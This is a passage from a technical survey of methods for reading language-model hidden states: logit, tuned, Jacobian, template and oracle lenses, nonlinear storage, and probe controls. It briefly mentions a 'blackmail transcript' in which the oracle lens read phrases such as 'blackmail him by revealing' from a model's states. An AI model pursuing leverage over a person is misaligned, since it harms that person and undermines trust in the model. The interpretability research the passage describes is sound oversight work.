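The first fragment often leaves the concept open. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, give the example of "black", which could begin "black hole" or "black coffee". The rest of the phrase is hard to read from the same state because the model predicts one token at a time:

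$$p(\text{black hole} \mid x) = p(\text{black} \mid x)\; p(\text{hole} \mid x, \text{black}).$$

The model computes the second factor only once "black" is part of its input, and it does so at the next position.

Averaging the tokens' directions doesn't solve the problem, since "black hole" and "hole black" have the same average. Gong and colleagues measured how much averaging loses in five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They took 500 words that are single tokens in all five models and split each into two fragments, such as "air" and "port". They used the Jacobian lens direction for the whole word as the correct answer. The average of the two fragments' directions was closest to the correct answer for only 23 to 67 per cent of the words, depending on the model. A direction derived from the model's own states after it had read both fragments was closest for at least 98 per cent.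 The models therefore combine the fragments in a way that averaging often fails to recover.

### The template lens

The template lens, which Gurnee and colleagues propose in an appendix, gives every word its own direction, however many tokens it has. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to the word without using it and stop just before it would appear. The team ran the model on these passages and averaged the states at the last position to get a vector $\mu_w(\ell)$ for word $w$ at layer $\ell$. The template is

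$$t_w(\ell) = (\Sigma_\ell + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\big(\mu_w(\ell) - \mu(\ell)\big),$$

where $\mu(\ell)$ and $\Sigma_\ell$ are the mean and covariance of the states over all the passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The dot product of a state with the template is the word's score.

Multiplying by the inverse covariance gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot regardless of the next word. Suppose two independent coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, and the average for "blackmail" is 5 above the overall mean in the first and 1 above it in the second. Ignoring $\lambda$, the template is (0.05, 1). The second coordinate gets 20 times the weight, despite its smaller difference from the mean, because it varies much less.

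On the blackmail transcript, the template lens listed "blackmail" itself. In a test on 126 prompts, each with an unstated intermediate concept of one to four tokens, the Jacobian lens found single-token concepts well but became much worse as the concepts got longer, while the template lens performed about equally at every length. Swapping the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the directions of the first fragments, "tch" and "beeth", did not have this effect.

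The team acknowledges several faults in the template lens. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes jumps to the final answer in early layers and skips the intermediate concept. This is expected, because its passages teach it to recognise which word comes next. Yet it also predicts that word unreliably. At the last layer, the model's next word was among the lens's top ten in only 67 per cent of cases, even counting only words in the lens's vocabulary. The team removed a few words from the vocabulary because they ranked high on many transcripts where they were irrelevant, but it admits that this is not a principled solution. The vocabulary also has to be fixed in advance, and each word takes a few hundred runs of the model. At 200 runs per word, the full list would need about 2.5 million runs.

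Gong and colleagues tested the template lens on the same five open models and found weaker results. They used 2,400 prompts that hint at a multi-token concept without naming it, and counted a success if the concept reached the top ten at any layer in a middle range. The template lens succeeded on 21.7 per cent of prompts. Their own method, the Concept Lens, succeeded on 36.6 per cent when built on the Jacobian lens and 54.5 per cent when built on the R-lens, another token-level readout.

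The Concept Lens treats high-ranked tokens as possible first tokens and has the model complete them into phrases. It then derives a direction for each phrase and compares it with the state. Its main weakness is that it often fails to generate the right phrase. The full method ranked the target in the top ten on 23 to 62 per cent of prompts, depending on the model and the underlying lens, but this rose to 80 to 99 per cent when the team added the target to the candidates by hand. The model also has access to the original prompt while it completes the phrases, so it may infer a candidate from the text instead of from the state. Comparing each candidate with the state reduces this advantage over a plain readout but doesn't remove it.

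### How the concepts fit together

A ranked list of single tokens shows which concepts are present but not how the model connects them, which is why Gurnee and colleagues describe it as a "bag of concepts". A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from the thought that a spider has eight legs or from a scene with eight spiders.

Suppose a model represented a picture by adding up vectors for "red", "square", "blue" and "circle". A red square next to a blue circle would then give the same state as a blue square next to a red circle. A model that can tell these pictures apart must also represent which colour goes with which shape, perhaps with a separate direction for "red square". The unembedding has no row for that combination, so the list would have no token for the difference even though the state contains it. Gurnee and colleagues think it plausible that models assign roles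 to concepts or combine them into relations, but they have not identified such a structure, so it is unclear how much of this information a list of tokens loses.

Their second extension, the oracle lens, returns short phrases, which can express some relations. They built it for Claude Haiku 4.5 using two additional models, a reconstructor and an oracle. The reconstructor learned from the templates to turn any phrase into a direction. The team then froze it and used reinforcement learning to train the oracle, which takes a state and proposes a set of phrases. The reconstructor converts these phrases into directions, and the oracle's reward depends on how much of the state a nonnegative weighted sum of these directions can reproduce.

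In the blackmail transcript, the oracle's phrases at an unremarkable word in an email's sign-off included "blackmail him by revealing" and "personal leverage over him". These phrases identify a target and a method, which the single tokens "black" and "ext" do not. On a faulty piece of code, one phrase was "delete keys while iterating", which describes the bug.

The oracle lens takes much more compute than the other lenses because it requires training two extra models. On average, its phrases accounted for only 31 per cent of the variance in held-out states after whitening (the same rescaling by covariance that the templates use). Some phrases are predictions of the upcoming text and others are comments on the situation, but the output does not mark which is which. The team suspects that freezing the reconstructor makes invented content less likely than in methods that produce free-text answers.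 The reconstructor may also share the templates' faults, since it learned from them.

A grammatical phrase can also suggest a relation that the state does not contain. The training reward depends only on the directions assigned to the phrases, so if "he blackmails her" and "she blackmails him" had nearly the same direction, the oracle would receive almost the same reward for either.

### Directions that the unembedding barely reads

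The entropy neurons described earlier write to directions that GPT-2's unembedding shrinks almost to zero. Singular values measure this shrinking for every direction. Any unembedding matrix can be written so that

$$W_U h = \sum_{i=1}^{d} s_i\,(v_i \cdot h)\,u_i,$$

where the $v_i$ are perpendicular directions in the space of states, the $u_i$ are perpendicular directions in the space of logits, and all have length 1. The singular value $s_i$ is the distance the logits move when the state moves one unit along $v_i$.

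In the toy model, moving the state one unit along its third coordinate changes the logits by (1, −1, 1). This change has length √3, so the singular value for that coordinate is about 1.73. The fourth coordinate, added in the discussion of normalisation, has a singular value of zero.

In real models, some directions also affect the logits much more than others. Miyashita found that the largest singular value in Qwen2.5-1.5B is about 135, the second is 23 and the twentieth is 14. A unit of content along the first direction therefore moves the logits nearly six times as far as a unit along the second.

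*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) studied the 5 per cent of directions with the smallest singular values in three LLaMA 2 models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, these are 256 of 5,120 directions. Cancedda calls them "dark" because the logit lens is most likely to miss them, and initially hypothesised that a model could keep long-range information there without disturbing its next-word prediction.

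The main use turned out to be attracting excess attention. An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention over the available positions, even when none of them holds anything useful. Models often direct the excess to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. In LLaMA 2 13B, the feed-forward network in the fourth layer adds a very long, almost entirely dark vector to the first token's state. This vector attracts the excess attention until the last few layers replace the vector with a prediction. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the vector appears at about the same depth as the massive activations at the first token, so the two are probably the same thing.

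To test this explanation, Cancedda removed different sets of directions from the states of LLaMA 2 13B and measured the prediction loss on 405 short English texts. Removing the dark directions from the first token alone caused a clear jump in the loss. Replacing the dark part of every other position with the dark part from a different text caused no such jump. Removing a quarter of all directions after layer 12, while keeping the dark ones, raised the loss only modestly, from 2.47 to 2.74.

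At the first position, the largest part of the state therefore barely affects the logits, while the normalisation shrinks everything else. The logits should then be close together, so a reader can learn little from their order. At most other positions, the swapping experiment suggests that LLaMA 2 needs little from the dark directions to predict text. A few tokens that also attract steady attention from many later positions may be exceptions. From about layer 13, their states have an unusually large dark part, though Cancedda could not establish whether they are additional sinks.

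Researchers can check for this problem by dividing the length of a state's dark part by the length of the rest. A high ratio indicates that the word list reflects only a small part of the state. The evidence that dark directions mainly serve attention sinks comes from LLaMA 2 models without instruction tuning, and other models may use these directions differently.

### Content that later layers erase

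Even a perfect list for one layer can be wrong for a later layer, because the layers in between can cancel the scores that the logit lens reads. In the toy model, before normalisation, the middle state contributes 6 to the logit of "spider" and the remaining layers contribute −6, for a total of 0.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found such a cancellation in a four-layer transformer with 512-entry states. They tracked how much of a component's output $b$ was still present in a later state $a$ with the projection ratio

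$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|b\|^2}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means it is gone. For one attention head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer, then fell close to 0 in the third. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91 per cent of the first-layer head's output.

The later heads' behavior depended on the first head's output. When the team removed that output from the later heads' input, the ratio after the third layer's attention was 0.91, compared with 0.12 normally. One possible reason for erasing is to free up space, since a model's neurons and attention heads together produce far more values than the residual stream has dimensions. Other components can use the content before it is erased.

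Direct logit attribution is misleading when later heads erase what an earlier head wrote. The method assigns the first head its full contribution and the later heads an opposite one, although much of the two cancels out. On ordinary text, the erasing heads removed on average about 61 per cent of the first head's apparent contribution to the logit gap between the model's top two tokens.

The team then wrote prompts to expose the error. For "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly predicted "bottom", and in the attribution results the first-layer head appeared to promote "bottom" over "top". But when the team replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts, its apparent contribution barely changed, so the head was not using the cupboard sentence to choose the word. The contributions of four other high-scoring heads did change, as expected.

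This example comes from one head in one very small model, so it shows that the error can happen but not how common it is. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers and changing the activations directly, to avoid mistaking a constant contribution for a response to the prompt.

### Answers that do not reach the output

Later layers may also suppress a correct answer. Datta and colleagues studied prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", whose correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3. Most of the models performed close to chance. Gemma and Qwen models nearly always answered "1", while LLaMA models spread their answers almost evenly.

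But linear probes could recover the correct count from the state at the word's last token with more than 80 per cent accuracy at most layers, even when the model answered wrongly. The team also applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that each model got wrong and tracked the probability of the model's answer minus that of the correct one. This gap widened sharply near the last layer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention heads added about 9 percentage points to the gap and the last feed-forward network added about 8. In LLaMA3.2-3B, nearly all the increase, about 7.5 points, came from the last feed-forward network. Larger and instruction-tuned models showed similar patterns.

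The widening gap is weaker evidence of suppression than it may seem. The team chose prompts that the model got wrong, so the wrong answer had to be ahead by the end. If an earlier readout gives both numbers a probability near zero, the gap has to open in a later layer, even if the correct answer never led. The model also makes its prediction at the end of the prompt, where the probes were less accurate than at the end of the word, so some information about the count may have been lost between the two positions. An experiment that copied activations between prompts supports suppression more directly. In that experiment, one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B consistently pushed the model away from the correct answer. Late suppression is plausible, but the logit lens figures alone do not establish how much of the failure it explains.

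A token's high rank at a middle layer does not show that the model will output it, because later layers can cancel its score or raise another token above it. The rank also does not show that the model will use the token in later computation, since later layers may not depend on the direction corresponding to that token.

A model can also use a word without outputting it. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" ranked first in the Jacobian lens's list at several middle layers partway through the word "crookedly". In the last layers, the top token was "edly", the rest of the word. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the top token at the same place changed from "nine" to "seven" and then to "edly" in later layers. The model copied the sentence without writing either number.

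## What does a linear readout miss when information is stored nonlinearly?

Apart from the rescaling in the final normalisation, the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens are all affine maps. They multiply a state by a fixed matrix and may add a fixed vector, so they can compute weighted sums of the state's coordinates but cannot multiply one coordinate by another. If a concept depends on a product of coordinates, these readouts can miss it completely, even though the state determines it exactly.

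### Three claims about linearity

Researchers who call language models linear may mean any of three things. The first is that models store concepts as directions, as the linear representation hypothesis holds, and that a state is a sum of these directions. The second is that a single affine map can replace the computation in all the layers after a given one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that the Jacobian lens makes this replacement with its average derivative. The third is that a linear map can recover whatever the model knows.

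Even when a model stores features as directions, a linear map may be unable to read out what later layers compute from them. Suppose one coordinate of a state represents whether a review contains "good" or "bad", and another represents whether "not" comes before that word. Both features are directions, but the review's sentiment depends on the two together, since "not bad" is favourable. No linear map can read the sentiment from these two coordinates, and no affine map can replace the layers that compute it.

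### The best affine readout

Let $h$ be the state and $y$ the quantity to recover, such as the value of a concept or the model's last state. The best affine readout, in the least-squares sense, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|y - (Wh + b)\|^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $b = \mathbb{E}[y] - W\mu$, where $\mu$ is the average state. Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero then gives

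$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - Wh - b)(h-\mu)^\top\big] = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad W^* = \text{Cov}(y,h)\,\Sigma^{-1},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the states. The remaining error must be uncorrelated with every coordinate of the state, because otherwise a small change to $W$ would reduce it. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, a mathematical study of the Jacobian lens, point out that this solution does not depend on the shape of the distribution or on $y$ being a smooth function of $h$.

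Some error usually remains, and it has two sources. Let $m(h) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid h]$ be the best prediction that any reader, linear or not, could make from the state. Since $y - m(h)$ is uncorrelated with every function of $h$, the error of the best affine readout splits into

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|y - m(h)\|^2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}\,\|m(h) - W^*h - b^*\|^2.$$

The left-hand term measures what the state does not determine, and the right-hand term measures what the state determines but an affine map cannot recover. A poor score gives only the sum of the two, so it cannot be used to tell whether the information is missing or stored nonlinearly.

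When the target is the model's own last-layer response, the nonlinear error should be smaller for later layers, which have less computation ahead of them. Yan and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen3-8B.

The Jacobian lens uses the average derivative of $y$ with respect to $h$, which equals the best linear fit $W^*$ if the states $h$ follow a normal distribution. Otherwise the two can differ. For example, suppose $h$ is a single number that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $y = h^3$. Then $y$ always equals $h$, so the best slope is 1, but the derivative $3h^2$ is 3 at both points, so its average is 3.

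The tuned lens minimises KL divergence instead of squared error, so its solution is not exactly $W^*$, but it misses the same kind of information.

### A concept that depends on two features

The review example is a case of exclusive-or, in which the answer depends on whether two inputs match. Let $a$ be +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", and let $b$ be −1 if "not" is present and +1 otherwise. The sentiment is the product $ab$. The two inputs are independent, and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1.

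| Review | $a$ | $b$ | Sentiment $y = ab$ | Best affine readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| bad | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| not good | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| not bad | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The covariance of the sentiment with $a$ is $\mathbb{E}[a^2b] = \mathbb{E}[b] = 0$, and the covariance with $b$ is zero for the same reason. Every linear function of $a$ and $b$ is therefore uncorrelated with the sentiment, so the best affine readout has zero slope. Its squared error is 1, the entire variance of $y$. All of this error comes from the readout being linear, because multiplying $a$ by $b$ recovers the sentiment perfectly.

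The average derivative does no better, because the derivative of $ab$ is $b$ with respect to $a$ and $a$ with respect to $b$, and both average to zero. Normalisation does not help either, because all four states have the same length.

A linear classifier can still get three of the four cases right if it classifies a review as favourable only when $a + b$ is greater than 1. Its only error is on "not bad". A linear classifier can therefore reach 75 per cent accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no concept even when the concept has no direction of its own.

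In real text the features would not be balanced. If 20 per cent of reviews contain "not", the average of $b$ is 0.6 and the best affine readout becomes $0.6a$. Its sign is right for the 80 per cent of reviews without "not" and wrong for the rest. The average accuracy would look respectable even though the readout fails on every review that requires the model to combine the two features.

The problem disappears once a layer computes the product $ab$ and writes it to a third coordinate. The state is then $(a, b, ab)$, and a linear readout can find the sentiment. Before that layer, a readout that shows "bad" and "not" but nothing like "favourable" may be accurate, since the model has represented both words but not yet combined them.

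The example also shows why a linear description of a model on one input proves little about a fixed readout. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) computes matrices that turn the input embeddings of a given text into the model's final output vector, with a relative error of about one in a million. The method holds the attention weights, the denominators of the normalisations and the nonlinear part of the activation functions at the values they take on that text, which makes the rest of the computation linear. It worked on models from several families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3.

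But each of these matrices is valid only for the text Golden computed it on. In the review example, holding $b$ at its current value makes the sentiment equal to $a$ for reviews without "not" and $-a$ for reviews with it. Both formulas are linear and exact, but they average to zero over balanced reviews. For any nonzero vector and any chosen output, some matrix maps the vector exactly to that output, so an exact match on one input is no evidence that a single matrix would work for all inputs.

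### Decoding facts with one map per relation

Real models are close to affine in some of their computation. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) studied 47 relations, such as the instrument a musician plays or the colour of a fruit. Most of their results come from GPT-J. For the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", they took the state at the end of the name in an earlier layer and the last state, from which the model predicts "trumpet". They looked for an affine map from the first state to the second that would work for every musician.

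Each map was estimated by averaging the model's derivative over eight examples, and its matrix was then multiplied by a constant because the average underestimated how much the output changes. For almost half of the relations, the map's top token matched the full model's on more than 60 per cent of new subjects. The top token matched far less often when the subject's state was read with the logit lens, which applies no map, or when a constant vector was added without a matrix.

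The team also used the maps in reverse to calculate which change to the state for Miles Davis should turn "trumpet" into "guitar", then made that change and let the model continue. On the relations they examined across layers, this worked about as well as inserting the complete state of a guitarist. Relations whose maps predicted the model well also tended to be easy to edit (a correlation of 0.84), so the later layers respond to these directions rather than merely correlating with them.

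Affine methods did badly on some relations. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no affine method that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched the model on more than 6 per cent of them, at any layer. Most of the worst relations have names of people or companies as answers. The researchers suggest that there are too many possible names for the model to encode linearly at one layer, and that it therefore uses a more complicated procedure over several layers.

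That explanation is plausible, but the failure does not show how the model stores the names. Eight examples cover few of the directions in a state with thousands of coordinates, and a map fitted to more data might do better. The state may also contain only the company's identity, which later layers use to look up the name. The successes also call for caution, because the team tested only facts the model got right, chose the best layer for each relation and checked only the first token of each answer. Relations with few possible answers are also easier to match by chance.

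Even the successes support only a limited version of the computation claim, because each relation needs its own map. The state for a person can contain both a sport and a university, but a readout with one fixed matrix per layer cannot rank both first. Hernandez and colleagues built an "attribute lens" that applies the map for a chosen relation before the unembedding. On a prompt about Bill Bradley, a senator who had played basketball and studied at Princeton, the sports map and the university map extracted different facts from the same states.

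The attribute lens can also find facts that the model does not output. In one test, prompts stated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, twice and then began the sentence a third time. GPT-J's top token was the true answer in 2 per cent of 11,891 prompts, but the attribute lens ranked the true answer first in 54 per cent. When the prompt stated the falsehood once and told the model to repeat it exactly, the figures were 3 and 63 per cent. However, the researcher has to know which relation to look for and needs examples of it to build the map.

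Whether the map can read a fact also depends on the layer. For the sport that an athlete plays, the map worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J and then failed abruptly. It kept working in later layers when the prompt listed names followed by sports, so that the sport was the next word. The team suggests that late layers replace facts about the current subject with information about the next token. A fact can therefore be linearly readable in the middle layers but not near the end, where the logit lens works best.

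### Days on a circle

In the strict version of the storage claim, each concept is a single direction that is more or less active. Days of the week do not fit this version. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and grouped directions that point in similar ways. In some groups, the states for the seven days lay in calendar order around a circle, as did the states for the twelve months.

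A circle could be two unrelated features plotted together, so Engels and colleagues count a feature as multi-dimensional only if no rotation splits it into two statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Real features meet this condition only to a degree, but the circles were among the highest-scoring candidates.

The team then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day problems correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On month problems, they answered 125 and 143 of 144. In early layers, moving the state to another day's point on the circle and setting the rest of the state to its average shifted the answer nearly as much as replacing the whole state. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it solved only 8 of the 49 day problems, about as many as expected from guessing. Finding a structure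 in a model's states therefore doesn't show that the model can compute with it.

A linear readout can still read a circle, because a circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, as Engels and colleagues point out. Suppose day $k$ is at the angle $2\pi k/7$ and each day has a readout row that points at its own position. When the state is at Monday, "Monday" scores 1, "Sunday" and "Tuesday" score 0.62, and the remaining days score −0.22 or −0.90. The correct day ranks first, but its neighbours always rank next, which a reader could mistake for model uncertainty about the day.

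The sum of a day and a number of days is much harder to read. If the day has angle $\alpha$ and the number has angle $\beta$, the answer has angle $\alpha + \beta$, and

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

This is again a sum of products. If the two angles are independent and spread evenly around the circle, the answer is uncorrelated with each of the four coordinates that encode them, as in the exclusive-or example. If a state held only the two circles, the best affine readout would do no better than a constant prediction until a layer had done the addition.

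It is also unclear whether the points between two days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifted Mistral's state towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday, which suggested a continuous scale of time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, with supporting checks on two other models. Clock times shifted the state along the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similarly small shifts.

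Time of day had its own direction, 88 degrees from the plane of the weekdays. Moving the state along the weekday circle barely changed the hour the model predicted for a train's departure, while an equally large move off the circle, in the direction that separates late times from early ones, changed it by one or two hours. Weekdays therefore behave like seven separate states arranged in a ring, and time of day is a nearly independent feature. This fits the storage claim better than a continuous ring would, and it means that a readout with only seven day names loses little by being unable to represent points between them.

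The same experiments count against the computation claim. When the team moved an early state around the circle at constant speed, the model's output hardly changed near each weekday but changed quickly in between. A single affine map would produce equal changes for equal steps along the same line. The response was much smoother when the team moved the state at layer 28 of 32, where little computation remains. Part of the pattern could come from the model having seven distinct words for the days, but a weaker version persisted when the team removed those words from the measured output.

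### Information stored as magnitude

A more serious exception would be a concept that has no direction or plane of its own. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports one in gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older type of network that reads one token at a time into a single state. The researchers trained GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols from a set of 30. The smallest networks gave each symbol the same direction wherever it appeared and recorded its position in the vector's length.

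Suppose symbol A has the direction (1, 0) and symbol B has (0, 1), with scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 for the first, second and third positions. The sequence A, B, A is then stored as the sum (1.01, 0.1). The network reads the first symbol as A, because A has the largest component, and subtracts (1, 0), which leaves (0.01, 0.1). B is now the largest, and subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0.01, 0), so the third symbol is A. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion" representation because each symbol becomes readable only after the network has removed the ones before it.

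If all eight sequences of three symbols are equally likely, the best affine readout explains 99 per cent of the variance in the first symbol, 1 per cent in the second and 0.01 per cent in the third. The state stores the third symbol exactly, like the third decimal place of a number, but a weighted sum cannot isolate it.

The team tried to replace one symbol in the stored sequence and checked whether the network's output changed accordingly. One kind of edit assumed that each position has its own linear subspace, and another assumed that each pair of neighbouring symbols has one. A third, the onion edit, assumed that each symbol has one direction, with a scale that depends on its position.

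| Size of state | Subspace per position (%) | Subspace per pair (%) | Onion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

The difference is likely due to limited space, since thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, far more than 64 coordinates can hold as clearly separate directions. Decoding the whole sequence at once also failed on the 64-unit networks, even with a nonlinear network as the probe. Decoding worked only with a probe that removed the symbols one by one.

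These results refute the claim that neural networks in general store everything as directions. They are much weaker evidence about language models, because the networks were tiny, were not transformers, and used linear storage when they were larger. Csordás and colleagues argue that language models may face similar pressure, since they have to fit very many features into a relatively small residual stream, but the paper does not test this. In a transformer, the final normalisation would erase the overall length of the state but not the ratios between its parts, so an onion code could in principle survive it.

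### Does the reader find the answer or compute it?

A more powerful readout, such as a small neural network trained on the states, could learn to multiply $a$ by $b$ and recover the sentiment of every review. But it would work equally well if the model never combined the two features, because the readout would be doing the multiplication.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare a probe to a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as on materials. To measure the skill, they train the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels. For part-of-speech tagging, for example, each distinct word gets a random tag that it keeps throughout. A probe can learn such a task only by memorising it. Barez and colleagues give the resulting measure, selectivity, as

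$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A probe that scores 97 per cent on real tags and 92 per cent on random ones has a selectivity of 5 points. Another that scores 96 and 70 per cent has a selectivity of 26 points, so its success is better evidence about the states. On part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. On the harder task of predicting grammatical links between words, the neural networks were more accurate, and the team could make them more selective with little loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most common way of limiting such a probe, often did not make it more selective.

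Random labels used as a control have to preserve any shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on hidden states from the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to predict which states would lead to success when patched into another run. Earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by recognising only a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the true labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results still beat this control. They beat it by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, where AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random successful state above a random unsuccessful one.

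Selectivity can reveal that a probe memorises labels, but not that it works out the answer by a simple rule. A probe that can only multiply pairs of coordinates has little capacity to memorise random labels, so it could be highly selective and still compute the sentiment rather than read it from the model's activations.

Changing a model's states usually gives better evidence than reading them, but even this can fail if the readout is powerful enough. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) used prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". They proposed a simple algorithm with one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. To test whether a model implements it, they transformed a state with an invertible map, replaced the part that should hold this variable with the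 same part from another prompt, and transformed the result back. They then measured how often the model's output changed as the algorithm predicts.

With an eight-layer nonlinear map, the score was close to 100 per cent on held-out prompts, even for Pythia models with random weights. Those models were untrained, so they could not have been implementing the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a suitable map exists for any algorithm and any network that solves the task. The key assumption is that a state preserves all information about the input. The map can then, in effect, identify the input, run the algorithm itself and return a state that produces the desired output.

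The proof shows only that such a map exists, not that a researcher could learn it from limited data. The language models in the experiments also had at most 410 million parameters. The results on random networks are still a strong warning. Linear maps did not have this problem in the same experiments. In the 410-million-parameter model, they came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their scores improved roughly as the model got better at the task.

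A linear readout's successes are informative because its power is limited. If it finds the sentiment of "not bad", some layer has probably combined the words already, because the readout could not. But if it fails, the information could be either missing or stored nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex a map to allow, but their results suggest comparing how simple and complex maps perform on trained and random models. As training progressed, nonlinear maps of only one or two layers became sufficient, so the simplest map that works on the trained model and fails on a random one is more informative than a high score from a complex map. Such comparisons are also needed because the onion edit worked on the large GRUs even though they stored each position linearly.

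### Readers that write text

Some newer methods use an entire language model to read a state. Patchscopes copies the state into a second prompt, often one that asks for a description, and has a model continue that prompt. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about states. A natural-language autoencoder uses one model to describe a state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. All three methods can return phrases and sentences, and a transformer can easily compute an exclusive-or.

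Language models used to read hidden states are far more capable than the small maps that succeeded on random networks. If a state contains only the words "the animal that spins webs", the reader can answer "spider" from its own knowledge, whether or not the model under study identifies the animal. High accuracy on questions with correct answers therefore doesn't show whether the reader found the answer in the state or supplied it itself.

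Control tasks are harder to interpret when the reader is itself a language model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a prompted language model as a probe for parts of speech. It scored 74.48 per cent when each word had a random tag, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By the usual measure, this small gap made it the least selective of the probes compared, but another test in the study suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that states cannot contain information about random labels. A state usually identifies the current word, and in this control the word determines the tag, so part of the high score may reflect what the states contain. The study used a fixed set of tags, so it is only indirect evidence about readers that write free text.

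A cleaner test uses prompts that the model gets wrong. If the model under study represents an eight-legged animal as having six legs, a faithful reader should report six, while a reader that relies on its own training will report eight. Another check is to keep the question fixed and replace the state with one from an unrelated text. Any part of the answer that stays the same probably comes from the reader.

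A natural-language autoencoder rebuilds the state from the description, which tests the description as a whole but not each statement in it. If four true phrases are enough to rebuild a state well, a fifth, invented phrase may barely affect the result. Inventions in fluent text are also harder to notice than the stray word fragments in a logit-lens list. A researcher can test a single claim by removing it and measuring whether the rebuilt state gets worse.

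## Does training a translator for each layer repair the readout?

The tuned lens learns from examples the constant missing from each layer and how that layer's directions differ from the last layer's. Because of its training loss, it predicts the model's output much better than the logit lens but is often worse at showing intermediate concepts.

### A constant and a matrix

Belrose and colleagues derived the tuned lens from the logit lens in two steps. The first was the learned constant $b_\ell$ described earlier, and the second was a learned matrix $A_\ell$ to correct for representation drift. This gives

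$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The matrix and the vector together are the translator for layer $\ell$. In the toy model, one lower layer stored its information with the first two coordinates swapped, and no single constant could correct the states for both "spider" and "eight". The matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

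corrects both, because it turns (−1, 5, 1) into (5, −1, 1) and the reverse.

Training a translator leaves the final normalisation and the unembedding unchanged, which keeps the translator small. For the largest GPT-2, each layer's translator has about 2.6 million parameters, while a separate unembedding would have 80 million per layer. Belrose and colleagues found that training a new unembedding also took many more steps and often gave worse predictions.

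Training changes only the translators and leaves the model's weights alone. If $p$ is the model's final distribution on a text $x$ and $q_\ell$ is the lens's distribution at layer $\ell$, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q_\ell(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

Each translator's matrix starts as the identity and its constant as zero, so the tuned lens starts out identical to the logit lens. Weight decay then pulls the translator back towards this starting point unless a change lowers the loss. The standard recipe trains for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. Training a full set of translators took less than an hour on a server with eight A40 GPUs.

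### Why match the model and not the text?

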